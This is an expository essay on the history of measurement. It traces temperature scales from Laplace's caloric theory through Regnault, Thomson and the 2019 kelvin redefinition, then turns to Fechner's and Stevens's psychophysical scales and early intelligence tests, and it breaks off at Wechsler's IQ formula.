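In 1821 Pierre-Simon Laplace tried to derive the linear law from the theory of caloric. He pictured every molecule of a gas as holding an amount c of free caloric, and wrote ρ for the density of the gas. The derivation has three steps:

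1. Two molecules repel each other with a force proportional to c². The pressure between two neighbouring layers of gas also grows with the density of each layer, which contributes ρ². So P = K₁ρ²c², where K₁ is a constant.
2. Caloric also passes through the space between molecules, and Laplace took temperature to be its density there. This is proportional to the caloric that each molecule gives off and absorbs, which depends on the caloric around it, ρc, and on its own store, c. So T = K₂ρc².
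3. Dividing one equation by the other gives P = (K₁/K₂)ρT. Density is inversely proportional to volume, so at constant pressure the volume of the gas is proportional to its temperature.

The algebra is sound, and if the premises were true, an evenly divided gas thermometer would be correct. But the argument defines temperature as the density of caloric, a fluid that nobody had detected, and the proportionalities in the first two steps are assumptions about how caloric behaves, so anyone who doubted caloric had no reason to accept the conclusion.

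### Regnault compares like with like

Henri Victor Regnault spent much of the 1840s measuring physical quantities relevant to steam engines for the French Ministry of Public Works. He asked whether thermometers of one type agree with each other, and set aside the question of which fluid follows the true temperature. To test a type, an experimenter makes several thermometers that differ in some feature of their construction, puts them in the same bath and compares the readings. If the readings disagree, that type of thermometer can't be giving the bath's temperature, whatever that temperature is. The requirement that the readings agree is called *comparability*.

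Dixon, in *A Treatise on Heat* (1849), describes the apparatus Regnault used for air. A glass bulb of dried air opens through a thin tube into one of two connected upright columns of mercury. When the bulb warms up, the air pushes the mercury away. The experimenter adjusts the amount of mercury until the near column is back at a fixed mark, so that the air keeps its original volume. The difference in height between the columns, together with the barometer reading, gives the pressure P. The handbook *High Temperatures* gives the formula that turns this into degrees:

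temperature = 100 × (P − P₀) / (P₁₀₀ − P₀)

where P₀ and P₁₀₀ are the pressures at the two fixed points. In one of Regnault's runs the pressure rose from 762.75 mm of mercury in ice to 1027.01 mm in a warm bath, a gain of 34.6%. Air gains about 0.3665% per degree, which makes the bath roughly 94.5 degrees. Regnault's figure, which allows for the swelling of the glass and for the cooler air in the thin tube, was 95.57.

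He measured the temperature of that cooler air with a mercury thermometer. The NYU notes explain why this apparent circularity did little harm. The tube held only a little air, at moderate temperatures where mercury thermometers hardly differ. A serious error from the tube could also have shown up in the test itself, which checked whether the final readings agreed.

To test mercury, Regnault compared thermometers made of different kinds of glass. All of them matched the air thermometer at 100 degrees. The table shows how many degrees above (+) or below (−) the air thermometer they read in hotter baths, for four kinds of glass.

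| Glass | Air at 150 | Air at 200 | Air at 250 | Air at 300 | Air at 350 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choisy-le-Roi crystal | +0.40 | +1.25 | +3.00 | +5.72 | +10.50 |
| Ordinary | −0.20 | −0.30 | +0.05 | +1.08 | +4.00 |
| Green | +0.30 | +0.80 | +1.85 | – | – |
| Swedish | +0.15 | +0.50 | +1.44 | – | – |

Between 0 and 100 degrees the mercury thermometers never differed by more than 0.3 degrees, but at 350 degrees two of them differed by 6.5. Pierre Dulong and Alexis Petit had earlier found that a mercury thermometer read more than 7 degrees higher than an air thermometer at about 300 degrees, partly because they used too high a figure for the expansion of air. Regnault's results show that this difference has no single correct value because it depends on the type of glass. At 300 degrees it is 1.08 degrees for ordinary glass and 5.72 for crystal.

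For gas thermometers he varied the density of the air, and then the gas itself. These are the readings at the highest temperature in each series, with the mercury result for comparison:

| Thermometers compared | Readings | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Mercury in crystal and in ordinary glass | 360.50 and 354.00 | 6.50 |
| Air, starting at 763 mm and at 583 mm | 339.68 and 339.39 | 0.29 |
| Air, starting at 751 mm and at 1486 mm | 324.33 and 324.20 | 0.13 |
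| Air and hydrogen | 325.40 and 325.21 | 0.19 |
| Air and carbon dioxide | 322.8 and 322.9 | 0.1 |
| Air and sulphur dioxide | 320.68 and 317.73 | 2.95 |

Regnault attributed differences of up to 0.2 degrees to experimental error. He concluded that air thermometers are comparable and decided to use no other kind above 100 degrees.

### Why the glass mattered for mercury

A liquid thermometer shows the expansion of the liquid minus the expansion of the glass. Dalton gives the expansion between the fixed points as 37.6% of volume for a gas, 2% for mercury, and 0.37% for a thin glass bulb. The glass therefore offsets almost a fifth of mercury's expansion but only a hundredth of a gas's. Marking the fixed points would correct for this if all glass expanded evenly, but Dixon explains that kinds of glass also differ in how their expansion changes at high temperatures. If a bulb expands by an extra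 ten-thousandth of its volume, a mercury reading drops by about 0.6 degrees and an air reading by a few hundredths of a degree.

Ordinary glass did well in the table up to 250 degrees partly by luck. Mercury and glass both expand faster as they get hotter, and Dalton had noticed that the glass's uneven expansion helps to hide the mercury's. Crawford had worried about the same kind of cancellation. Crystal glass doesn't offset the mercury's uneven expansion nearly as well.

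Regnault also found that gases do not all expand alike. At constant volume, the pressure of air rises by 0.3665% per degree, that of carbon dioxide by 0.3688% and that of sulphur dioxide by 0.3845%. The historian of science William Whewell declined to treat the law of equal expansion as disproved, because different observers disagreed just as much about a single gas. His objection is reasonable for earlier work, since Gay-Lussac's figure for air had been 0.375%, but it is weak against the results of Regnault and Gustav Magnus, who worked independently in Paris and Berlin. Their figures for sulphur dioxide differ by about 0.001 of a percentage point, while sulphur dioxide and air differ by 0.018.

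This result removed much of the caloric theorists' case for gases, but it did not rule out the air thermometer. A thermometer maker can measure each gas's expansion at the two fixed points and divide the scale accordingly. Carbon dioxide expands more than air, yet thermometers filled with the two gases agree to about 0.2 degrees at 160, 267 and 323 degrees. Their agreement depends only on whether the two gases' expansion is spread over the temperature range in the same way.

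### What a comparable thermometer may still get wrong

Regnault's test needs very little theory. De Luc had to assume that no heat disappears in mixing and that water's heat capacity is constant. Regnault assumed that a bath has only one temperature at a time, which Chang calls the *principle of single value*. Neither logic nor experiment can prove this principle, but it is hard to see how temperature could be a quantity without it. Granados Mateo accordingly describes comparability as a minimum condition for measuring anything, so a type of thermometer that fails the test has a real defect.

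Passing the test is much weaker evidence than failing it, partly because the result depends on what counts as a type of thermometer. Mercury thermometers all made from one batch of ordinary glass might well have agreed. Gas thermometers as a single type, however, fail by almost 3 degrees at 320 because of sulphur dioxide, not far from the 4.6 degrees between the two mercury thermometers at 300. Regnault based his verdict on comparing air with mercury in any glass. The best defence of this choice is practical. Air is available everywhere, and filling a bulb with a quarter less of it changed the reading by only 0.3 degrees, whereas makers could not easily reproduce a particular glass. There is always another feature to vary, as Granados Mateo notes, so an experimenter has to judge when to stop.

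Regnault's test could also have passed two fluids, or none. If alcohol thermometers had all agreed with each other and air thermometers had too, while alcohol and air disagreed, the test could not have chosen between them. Regnault avoided this partly because air, hydrogen and carbon dioxide gave nearly the same readings. In the 1880s Pierre Chappuis, working with finer instruments at the International Bureau of Weights and Measures, found consistent differences between gases over the range from 0 to 100 degrees, of about 0.01 degrees between nitrogen and hydrogen and up to 0.06 between nitrogen and carbon dioxide. The Bureau therefore had to name one gas and one starting pressure for its standard. *High Temperatures* records its choice as hydrogen at constant volume, with a pressure of 1000 mm of mercury in melting ice.

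The most serious gap in the test is that it does not settle how the degrees should be spaced, which was the original problem. If someone relabelled every air thermometer by Dalton's rule, so that each degree stood for an equal multiplication of the pressure, the thermometers would read about 54 in a bath where Regnault's read 50. They would agree with each other just as well as before, and their largest disagreement, 0.29 degrees near 340, would shrink to about 0.15. A consistently distorted scale therefore passes the test, and nothing in Regnault's comparisons favours his rule over Dalton's. The NYU notes on high-temperature measurement say that he did not establish that air expands linearly with temperature, and that his tests went no higher than about 340 degrees.

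Physicists at the time understood this. Dixon called the air thermometer the most perfect one known, but wrote that it could "no longer be regarded as a true measure" of the forces that change a body's temperature, and that the choice of a standard was to some extent arbitrary. There was no argument for one particular spacing until William Thomson defined temperature theoretically. *On a Practical Constant-Volume Air Thermometer* reports that Regnault's air thermometers agreed with Thomson's definition in practice.

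## Thomson's absolute temperature: defining a scale by theory

William Thomson, a young professor at Glasgow who later became Lord Kelvin, thought Regnault's air thermometer was excellent for practical work but unsatisfactory as a definition of temperature. In *On an Absolute Thermometric Scale founded on Carnot's Theory* (1848), he objected that gases differ slightly from one another, so an exact definition has to name one gas at one pressure, and temperature then depends on how that gas expands. He called the scale in use "an arbitrary series of numbered points of reference", close enough together for practical needs.

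Thomson also rejected a scale on which equal additions of heat produce equal rises in temperature. Heat capacity varies with temperature, and differently in different substances, so such a scale would again depend on the substance chosen. He wanted a scale that would be the same whatever the thermometer contained. According to the NYU notes, this is what he meant by "absolute" in 1848, and he was not yet counting temperature from an absolute zero.

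### An engine whose contents don't matter

A heat engine takes in heat at a high temperature, does work, and gives off heat at a lower temperature. In a steam engine the heat enters at the boiler and leaves at the condenser, where the steam turns back into water. In 1824 the French engineer Sadi Carnot asked how much work the best possible engine could get from a given amount of heat. He compared the engine to a waterwheel, with heat doing work as it passes from a hot body to a cold one, as water does by falling.

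Thomson, in *An Account of Carnot's Theory of the Motive Power of Heat* (1849), describes an ideal steam engine of this kind. It is a cylinder with insulated walls, a base that conducts heat perfectly, and a piston with water and steam beneath it. Next to it are a hot body, a cold body and an insulating stand. A cycle has four strokes:

1. The cylinder stands on the hot body. Water evaporates and the steam pushes the piston up, while an amount of heat Q₁ flows in at constant temperature.
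2. The cylinder stands on the insulating stand. The piston keeps rising, and since no heat can enter, the contents cool to the temperature of the cold body.
3. The cylinder stands on the cold body. Someone pushes the piston down, steam condenses, and an amount of heat Q₂ flows out.
4. The cylinder goes back on the stand. More pushing warms the contents to their starting temperature and returns the piston to its starting place.

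The steam pressure is higher when the piston rises than when it falls, so the engine does more work than it takes to push the piston back. If there is no friction, and heat only passes between things at practically the same temperature, the engine is *reversible*. Running it backwards uses exactly the work it produced and carries the same heat back to the hot body.

Thomson used reversibility to show that the contents of the cylinder don't matter. Suppose an air engine got more work than the steam engine from the same heat. It could drive the steam engine backwards, returning to the hot body all the heat the air engine had taken, and some work would be left over. The pair would produce work from nothing, which is impossible. All reversible engines working between the same two bodies must therefore get the same work from the same heat. Since the work from a given amount of heat depends only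 on the two temperatures, Thomson could use it to measure them.

### Equal work for every degree

On the scale Thomson proposed in 1848, a unit of heat that descends by one degree in an ideal engine always produces the same work. To compare this scale with the air thermometer, he calculated the work from Regnault's measurements of the pressure and latent heat of steam. His unit of heat was the amount that warms a pound of water by one degree Celsius. It produces 4.960 foot-pounds of work when it descends from 1 degree to 0 on the air thermometer, but only 3.837 when it descends from 100 to 99. A degree on the air thermometer therefore covers less of Thomson's scale at higher temperatures.

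The descent from 100 to 0 yields 435.695 foot-pounds, and from 50 to 0 yields 232.185. If the new scale agrees with the air thermometer at 0 and 100, a bath at 50 on the air thermometer is at 100 × 232.185 / 435.695, or 53.3 degrees, on the new scale. Thomson had to estimate the density of steam for this calculation, and warned that the estimates could be badly wrong near 230 degrees.

Like Dalton's scale, this one has no lowest temperature, since no finite number of its degrees reaches down to the −273 degrees at which an air thermometer runs out. In 1881 Thomson added a note to *On an Absolute Thermometric Scale founded on Carnot's Theory* that relates a temperature θ on this scale to a temperature t on his later one:

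θ = 100 × (log t − log 273) / (log 373 − log 273)

The later scale has almost the same spacing as the air thermometer, but its zero is at about −273 degrees Celsius. Each degree of θ therefore multiplies t, the temperature on the later scale, by the same factor, about 1.0031. Dalton had proposed very nearly this spacing for gases, so θ, the first scale that didn't depend on any substance, agreed better with his spacing than with Regnault's.

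### The ratio of two quantities of heat

Carnot had assumed that all the heat entering an engine also leaves it, as water does in a waterwheel, and Thomson still accepted this in 1848. James Joule had evidence that friction generates heat, and argued that heat and work can turn into each other. Thomson mentioned Joule's view in a footnote in 1848 and adopted it by 1851. On this view, an engine turns some of its heat into work, W = J(Q₁ − Q₂), where J converts units of heat into units of work.

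The argument about reversible engines needs a small correction. If the air engine were more efficient than the steam engine, the surplus work would now come from heat drawn out of the cold body, with no other change. The second law of thermodynamics rules this out, so the conclusion still holds.

Joule and Thomson, in *On the Thermal Effects of Fluids in Motion* (1854), gave a new definition. The temperatures of the two bodies are in the same ratio as the heat that an ideal engine takes in at one and gives out at the other:

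T₁ / T₂ = Q₁ / Q₂

This fixes only the ratios of temperatures. To get numbers, one also has to choose the size of the degree, for instance by putting 100 degrees between melting ice and steam. Suppose that an ideal engine working between those two points takes in 1,366 units of heat for every 1,000 it gives out. Then

T(steam) = 1.366 × T(ice)

T(steam) − T(ice) = 100

0.366 × T(ice) = 100

and melting ice is at 273.2 degrees, with steam at 373.2. The result is sensitive to the heat ratio, since a ratio of 1.367 would put melting ice at 272.5. Nobody had measured this ratio with an engine. The figure 0.366 is the fraction by which air expands between the two points, which Thomson had used in 1848 to locate the end of the air thermometer's scale. Whether the heat ratio really has the same value was a question for experiment.

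On this scale, an ideal engine that gives out 273 units of heat to melting ice takes in 274 from a body one degree hotter, 323 from a bath 50 degrees hotter, and 373 from steam. Each extra degree adds one unit of heat, which the engine turns into work.

Both definitions are independent of any substance, yet they disagree about which intervals of temperature are equal:

| Air thermometer (°C) | 1848 scale | 1854 scale, with ice at 273.7 |
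|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 273.7 |
| 50 | 53.3 | 323.7 |
| 100 | 100 | 373.7 |
| 150 | 141.9 | 423.8 |
| 200 | 180.4 | 473.9 |

Joule and Thomson started from *Carnot's function*, the work that an ideal engine gets per unit of heat and per degree at a given temperature. They wrote that temperature could be defined as this function or any function of it. Theory alone did not determine which to use. They chose the reciprocal of Carnot's function because it nearly matched the air thermometer's reading plus 273, which kept the new scale close to the one already in use.

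### From the definition to a real instrument

The definition specifies the quantity X in the problem of nomic measurement, but it doesn't supply an observable quantity Y from which to infer X. Every real engine has friction, and heat flows at a useful rate only when there is a difference in temperature. An experimenter therefore can't run an ideal engine between ice and a bath and measure Q₁ and Q₂. In Chang's account, which the NYU notes summarise, Thomson had to imagine a concrete system that fits the abstract definition and then find real apparatus that approximates that system.

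Joule and Thomson pointed out that even a complete record of a gas's pressure in every state would give no information about absolute temperature. Such a record fits Dalton's spacing of degrees as well as Regnault's, so more measurements with ordinary gas thermometers were not enough, and some measurement had to involve heat.

An ideal gas provides the link. Its pressure times its volume is proportional to the temperature t on its own gas thermometer, counted from the point where the product would reach zero. All the heat it absorbs while expanding at constant temperature becomes work, an assumption known as Mayer's hypothesis. *Standard Scale of Temperatures*, a chapter of the handbook *High Temperatures*, puts such a gas through Carnot's four strokes. With heat in units of work, the argument runs like this:

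1. In the first stroke the gas expands at temperature t₁. It absorbs heat Q₁ = R × t₁ × log r, where r is the factor by which its volume grows and R is a constant.
2. In the third stroke someone compresses it at temperature t₂, and it gives out Q₂ = R × t₂ × log s, where s is the factor by which its volume shrinks.
3. The second and fourth strokes run between the same two temperatures without any exchange of heat, so they change the volume by equal factors in opposite directions. That makes r equal to s, the logarithms cancel, and Q₁/Q₂ = t₁/t₂.

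A thermometer filled with an ideal gas would therefore show absolute temperature exactly. Real gases depart from ideal behaviour, and the remaining task was to find out by how much.

### Forcing gas through a plug

Joule and Thomson pumped compressed air through a long coil of copper pipe in a water bath, which brought the air to the temperature of the bath. The air then expanded as it seeped through cotton wool or silk packed into a boxwood nozzle, which kept heat out, and a thermometer measured its temperature as it emerged. Changes in pressure could disturb this temperature for almost half an hour, so they ran the pump for at least an hour and a half before recording anything.

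An ideal gas would come out at the temperature at which it went in. The air came out slightly colder, by 0.105 degrees when the pressure fell by 6.2 pounds per square inch and by 1.14 degrees when it fell by 65.2. The theory of heat engines relates this cooling to absolute temperature:

cooling per unit fall in pressure = (t × dv/dt − v) / (J × K)

Here v is the volume of a unit mass of the gas, dv/dt is how much that volume grows per degree at constant pressure, K is the gas's heat capacity, and t is the absolute temperature. Because t appears in the formula by itself, measuring the cooling provides the information that pressure readings lack. If the cooling is zero at every temperature, v is proportional to t, and an evenly divided gas thermometer is correct. If the cooling is small, the thermometer needs a small correction.

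Air's expansion alone would put melting ice at 272.85 degrees. Joule and Thomson combined this with the cooling measurements and got 273.68 by one method and 273.72 by another. A third calculation, using the engineer William Rankine's formula for air, gave about 272.8. They settled on 273.7 and thought it might be wrong by two or three tenths of a degree. The modern value is 273.15, so they were off by 0.55 degrees, about twice what they had allowed for. By their figures, Regnault's standard air thermometer was off by less than 0.05 degrees between the fixed points and read 0.41 degrees too low at 300.

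Joule and Thomson later tried other gases and reported the results in Part IV of *On the Thermal Effects of Fluids in Motion* (1862). For a pressure drop of 100 inches of mercury, about 3.3 atmospheres, air cooled by 0.88 degrees at 7°C and by 0.51 at 93°C. Carbon dioxide cooled about five times as much as air at 7°C, while hydrogen warmed very slightly. In air, the cooling varied almost exactly as the inverse square of the absolute temperature. Carbon dioxide followed this law less well, cooling by 2.14 degrees at 97.5°C where the formula gave 2.52.

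### Correcting a thermometer with its own readings

These experiments used the kind of thermometer they were meant to correct. Mercury thermometers measured the cooling, and Regnault's figures for the expansion of air came from the air thermometer itself. The circle appears openly in a method that Hugh Callendar and Henri Le Chatelier developed in 1887. They wrote the law of a real gas as

pv = (1 − φ)RT

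where T is the absolute temperature and φ measures the departure from an ideal gas. From the experiments of Joule and Thomson, they had for air

φ = 0.001173 × (p/p₀) × (T₀/T)³

where p₀ is atmospheric pressure and T₀ is the temperature of melting ice. One needs φ to find T, and T to find φ. They began by putting the uncorrected reading of the air thermometer in place of T. The resulting φ gives a corrected reading, which can go back into the formula for another round.

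This works because the correction changes slowly with temperature. Callendar's correction for a constant-pressure air thermometer is 0.084 degrees at 200 and 0.20 degrees at 300, so it grows by about 0.0012 degrees for each degree of temperature. If the thermometer reads 300 when the temperature is 300.2, calculating the correction for 300 gives a correction that is wrong by 0.2 × 0.0012, or 0.00024 degrees. A second round, starting from the corrected reading, reduces the error to less than a millionth of a degree.

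Errors in measuring the cooling have little effect for a similar reason. If the degrees of the mercury thermometer are 1% too large, the correction of 0.2 degrees is off by only 0.002 degrees. But repeating the calculation does not reduce this error, and only a better measurement of the cooling removes it.

The procedure depends on a good starting point, which Regnault's air thermometer provided. If the correction had changed by more than one degree per degree of temperature, each round would have made the error larger. According to the NYU notes, one also has to check, in principle, that the corrections shrink for every gas and that all the gases end up on the same scale. Joule and Thomson stopped after one correction.

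Melting ice offers a test of whether the gases do end up on the same scale, since it has only one absolute temperature. *Standard Scale of Temperatures* reports a calculation of that temperature from several gases, including these three:

| Gas | Ice point from the gas thermometer | Ice point after correction |
|---|---|---|
| Hydrogen | 273.08 | 272.8 |
| Air | 272.43 | 273.27 |
| Carbon dioxide | 268.47 | 274.83 or 273.48 |

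The two corrected values for carbon dioxide use different measurements of its cooling, the first by Thomson and the second by Natanson. The three gases disagree by 4.6 degrees before correction. After correction, they disagree by 2.0 degrees with Thomson's measurement and by 0.7 with Natanson's. Calculations published between 1903 and 1908, with better data, all fell between 273.11 and 273.17. Thomson's definition requires this agreement, but the experimenters' choice of gases did not guarantee it.

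The corrections were less certain far from the temperatures at which anyone had measured the cooling. Callendar calculated that a constant-volume air thermometer needs a correction of 0.09 degrees at 300 degrees, less than a quarter of what Joule and Thomson had found in 1854. In 1862 Joule and Thomson also assumed that gases obey Boyle's law exactly at very high temperatures, which Thomson later recognised as false. Such errors were too small to matter for most purposes. Even at 1,000 degrees, Callendar's correction for the constant-volume air thermometer was about 0.6 degrees.

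### What thermometry gained

The 1854 definition changed temperature from an interval scale to a ratio scale. Baths at 30 and 60 degrees Celsius are at about 303 and 333 degrees on the absolute scale, so the second has about 1.1 times the temperature of the first. This ratio has a physical meaning, because an ideal engine running between the two baths takes in about 1.1 units of heat for each unit it gives out.

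The zero of this scale is the temperature at which an ideal engine would give out no heat. *The Problem of Coordination* notes that the laws of thermodynamics make it impossible to cool anything that far. The zero depends partly on the 1854 decision to treat the ratio of the heats, which is a fact about engines, as the ratio of the temperatures. The 1848 scale describes the same engines but has no zero of this kind, because it places the same state infinitely far down.

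Because Thomson's scale did not depend on any particular substance, it was easier to test and extend. If a gas still gave a different ice point after careful correction, that would be evidence of a mistake in the measurements or the theory, whereas under Regnault's definition it would only have shown that the gases differed. The radiation from a glowing furnace can also be used to measure temperature, because the radiation from a small opening in an evenly heated enclosure depends only on the enclosure's temperature. *Standard Scale of Temperatures* describes how this method extends the scale to temperatures that gas thermometers cannot measure.

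Equal degrees also acquired a meaning outside thermometry. The same T determines the greatest possible efficiency of an engine, which is 100/373, or about 27%, between the temperatures of steam and ice. It also appears in the gas laws, in the cooling of a gas forced through a plug, and in the equations that relate a fluid's heat capacities to its pressure and volume. Joule and Thomson noted that those equations became simpler when written with the new temperature. These connections provide a stronger argument for even spacing than Regnault had, although it still relies on simplicity.

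### The kelvin since 2019

Joule and Thomson defined the degree by two fixed points, the melting point of ice and the boiling point of water, only to match existing thermometers. Because the zero is already fixed, they thought it far better in principle to assign a number to a single temperature and then measure whether the interval between the two points is exactly 100 degrees. An international conference adopted this plan in 1954. It set the triple point of water, the one temperature at which ice, liquid water and vapour can exist together, at exactly 273.16 kelvins. The interval between the old fixed points turned out to be about 99.97 kelvins.

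This left the size of the kelvin dependent on one substance, water. Since 20 May 2019 the definition has used *Boltzmann's constant*, k, which converts temperature into energy. Its value is fixed at exactly 1.380649 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. In a gas at equilibrium, the average energy of an atom's motion from place to place is 3/2 × kT, so one kelvin is the rise in temperature that adds about 2.07 × 10⁻²³ joules to that average.

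Nobody measures the energy of single atoms to find the temperature of a bath. One method is to measure the speed of sound in argon. At low pressure the speed u satisfies

u² = 5kT / (3m)

where m is the mass of an argon atom. A speed of 307.8 metres per second gives a temperature of about 273.1 kelvins. Argon is not an ideal gas either, so experimenters repeat the measurement at several pressures and work out what the speed would be at zero pressure.

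Before 2019, metrologists used the same equation to find k by measuring the speed of sound at the triple point of water, where T was 273.16 K by definition. In 2019 they fixed k at the value these and other experiments had given, so that the size of the kelvin would not noticeably change. The temperature of the triple point is now measured, and a better experiment could show that it differs slightly from 273.16 K.

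## Sensation and mental ability: scales built without a settled theory

In the 1850s, the German physicist Gustav Fechner set out to measure the strength of sensations. Thomson could define temperature through the theory of heat engines, but Fechner had no comparable theory of sensation. Luchetti (2024) recounts in *Epistemic circularity and measurement validity in quantitative psychology* that Fechner wanted to study how processes in the nervous system give rise to experience, but physiologists knew too little about the brain. He could only vary the stimulus, such as a weight or a light, and record what people noticed.

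### Fechner's unit of sensation

In 1834 the physiologist Ernst Weber found that the smallest noticeable increase in a stimulus is a roughly constant fraction of that stimulus. Appalachian State University's *October 22, 1850* gives an example in which the fraction is 4%. A person holding 100 grams just notices the difference when the weight becomes 104 grams, while a weight of 1,000 grams has to become 1,040. Weber's law relates one physical amount to another, and the person only reports whether two stimuli differ. As Algom points out in *The Weber–Fechner Law* (2021), the law contains no measure of sensation.

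Fechner took the *just noticeable difference*, or jnd, as his unit of sensation. With w for Weber's fraction, the usual textbook derivation runs like this:

1. Start at I₀, the weakest stimulus a person can detect, and call its sensation zero.
2. By Weber's law the next distinguishable stimulus is I₀(1 + w), and after n steps the stimulus is I = I₀(1 + w)ⁿ.
3. Taking logarithms gives the number of steps, n = log(I/I₀) / log(1 + w).
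4. Assume that every step adds the same amount of sensation, c, and that these amounts add up. Then S = cn = k log(I/I₀), where k = c / log(1 + w).

Suppose the lightest weight a person can feel is 10 grams. With w at 0.04, 100 grams is 58.7 steps above that threshold and 1,000 grams is 117.4 steps above. According to Fechner's law, the second weight feels twice as heavy as the first, although it weighs ten times as much.

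Experimenters tested Weber's law and found that it is only approximate, especially for very weak stimuli. The fourth step is harder to test, because someone would have to compare the sensation added between 100 and 104 grams with the sensation added between 1,000 and 1,040. That requires a measure of sensation, which the jnds were supposed to provide. Critics such as the physiologist Johannes von Kries and the psychologist William James objected that Fechner had no independent evidence that jnds are equal or that they add up like grams.

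Luchetti points out another assumption, that all people have much the same physiology. Fechner was his own subject when he compared weights. He repeated each comparison many times to average out his inconsistency, but this could not show whether other people's senses worked differently. Regnault could put two thermometers in the same bath and compare their readings, but nobody can compare two people's sensations this way.

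*The Fechnerian Idea* (Dzhafarov and Colonius, 2011) argues that the textbook derivation isn't Fechner's own. Fechner assumed that the felt difference between two stimuli depends only on their ratio, and that felt differences add up. Write F(2) for the felt difference when a stimulus doubles and F(3) for when it triples. Doubling a stimulus and then tripling it multiplies it by six, so F(2) + F(3) = F(6). Only a logarithm satisfies this rule for all ratios. The derivation is sound and doesn't use just-noticeable differences (jnds), but its assumption that only the ratio matters is as hard to test as the assumption that jnds are equal.

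Fechner gave his best defence in *My own viewpoint on mental measurement* (1887). Astronomers had long sorted stars into classes of magnitude so that the steps in brightness looked equal. When others later measured the light with instruments, the steps turned out to be roughly equal ratios of physical brightness, as Fechner's law requires. This is better evidence than just noticeable differences alone, because the astronomers judged differences they could plainly see and did not know the law. But the defence assumes that two differences are equal when they look equal.

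### Stevens asks for numbers

S. S. Stevens, the psychologist who classified the types of scale, preferred a more direct method. In *magnitude estimation*, people hear a series of tones and give each a number in proportion to how loud it seems. In *Problems and Methods of Psychophysics* (Stevens, 1958), he reports that these numbers follow a power law, ψ = M × Iᵇ, where ψ is the strength of the sensation and M sets the unit. The exponent b differs between senses. Most of the values below come from Appalachian State University's *Stevens' Power Law*, but the value for electric current comes from Stevens.

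| Sensation | Stimulus | Exponent | Doubling the stimulus multiplies the sensation by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | Light from a target in the dark | 0.33 | 1.26 |
| Loudness | Sound pressure | 0.67 | 1.59 |
| Length | Projected line | 1.0 | 2.00 |
| Sweetness | Concentration of sugar | 1.3 | 2.46 |
| Effort | Force of a squeeze | 1.7 | 3.25 |
| Shock | Electric current through the fingers | 3.5 | 11.3 |

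Doubling the stimulus always adds the same amount to the sensation under Fechner's law, but always multiplies the sensation by the same factor under Stevens's law.

Stevens also concluded that jnds are unequal. He measured loudness in *sones*, a unit based on people's judgements of how many times louder one sound is than another. People confuse tones of 100 and 101 sones more often than tones of 1.0 and 1.5 sones, although the first pair is twice as far apart in sones. This counts against Fechner only if the sone scale is right. Algom objects that Stevens never justified treating the numbers people give as proportional to their sensations. Someone who says "twenty" for one tone and "ten" for another may not hear the first as twice as loud.

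The same experiments on jnds can lead to either law. The Swedish psychologist Gösta Ekman proposed that each jnd adds a constant percentage to the sensation, rather than the constant amount Fechner assumed. Combined with Weber's law, this gives a power law. The exponent for heaviness is 1.45, so each 4% step in weight must make the weight feel just under 6% heavier. Doubling a weight takes 17.7 such steps, which multiply its perceived heaviness by about 2.7. Under both assumptions, the person says "heavier" at exactly the same points.

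Fechner's number for a stimulus is the logarithm of the number this power law gives it, apart from the choice of unit and zero. Thomson's two temperature scales are related in the same way, but other laws of heat gave physicists a reason to prefer the later one. Psychologists had few other laws of sensation to help them choose between their scales.

A failure of Fechner's formula doesn't show which of its premises is false. McBride (1983), in *Psychophysics*, argued that the formula's poor fit to loudness could be due to Weber's law, in which case jnds could still be equal. According to Algom, the smallest noticeable increase in a sound's intensity grows as the intensity to the power of about 0.8 or 0.9, whereas under Weber's law the power would be 1. If jnds are equal, loudness would then grow roughly as the intensity to the power of 0.1 or 0.2. This is a power law like Stevens's, but his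 exponent for intensity is higher, about 0.3.

A version of Regnault's test is possible here, because several procedures should give the same spacing. Stevens found that they tend to agree for pitch and for position on a line. When people choose the midpoint between two pitches, it falls about where their magnitude estimates would put it. For loudness and brightness, the chosen midpoint is systematically lower than the magnitude estimates would put it. Stevens trusted the estimates and attributed the error to the choice of midpoint, but the disagreement alone shows only that the two procedures can't both be right.

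*A unified framework for perceived magnitude and discriminability of sensory stimuli* (Zhou, Duong and Simoncelli, 2024) describes the relationship between people's ratings of stimuli and their ability to tell them apart as still "controversial and unresolved". In its model, a stimulus produces an internal response that varies randomly from one occasion to the next. Ratings reflect the average response, while the ability to tell two stimuli apart depends on how steeply that average rises relative to the size of the random variation, or noise. Weber's law can therefore arise from a logarithmic response with constant noise, or from a power-law response whose noise grows in proportion to the response. *An internal representation of contrast based on magnitude estimation compatible with discrimination* notes that infinitely many combinations of average response and noise fit the same discrimination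 data.

Ratings can narrow the choice. If their average measures the response and their scatter measures the noise, experimenters can use both to predict which stimuli the same people will confuse in a separate experiment. Wrong predictions would count against the framework. The framework still relies on Stevens's assumption that ratings reflect sensations, but it lets experimenters check the consequences.

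Luchetti calls Fechner's scale a successful first step in epistemic iteration because it gave later researchers precise predictions to test and correct. That is fair to Fechner, whose experimental methods are still in use. But Joule and Thomson's corrections brought thermometers using different gases closer to a single temperature scale, and 150 years of work on sensation have not produced similar agreement between procedures.

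### Choosing items and setting the average at 100

Alfred Binet and Théodore Simon published their first intelligence test in Paris in 1905 to identify schoolchildren who needed special teaching. The tasks included repeating digits, comparing lengths and defining common words. They had no theory that determined which tasks belonged in the test, so they used age and teachers' judgments as outside references. They expected older children to pass a task more often than younger ones, and pupils whom teachers considered bright to do better than pupils of the same age considered slow.

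People first checked mental tests against teachers' opinions, just as they had first checked thermometers against bodily sensation. Those opinions were rough, but nobody would have believed a test that contradicted most of them. Once a test agreed with teachers in general, people could trust it over an individual teacher who had mistaken a shy child for a slow one. But this agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because teachers and tests may both favour children who have learned more at school.

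In 1908 Binet and Simon grouped the tasks by the age at which most children could pass them. A child who managed the tasks typical of eight-year-olds had a *mental age* of eight, whatever the child's actual age. This tied ability to an outside unit, the year, much as METR's time horizon later tied the ability of AI systems to human working time. But ability need not grow by the same amount from age four to five as from fourteen to fifteen. Binet and Simon described their results as a classification, and did not think intellectual qualities could be measured the way lengths are.

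In 1912 the German psychologist William Stern proposed dividing mental age by actual age. Lewis Terman multiplied the result by 100 in his American version of the test, so an eight-year-old with a mental age of ten had an *intelligence quotient*, or IQ, of 125. The quotient fails for adults, because average test performance stops rising with age. If it stops rising at 16, an average person of 40 gets an IQ of 40.

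David Wechsler's test of 1939 replaced the quotient with a comparison between people of similar age. In its modern form the formula is

IQ = 100 + 15 × (raw score − average of the age group) / standard deviation of the age group

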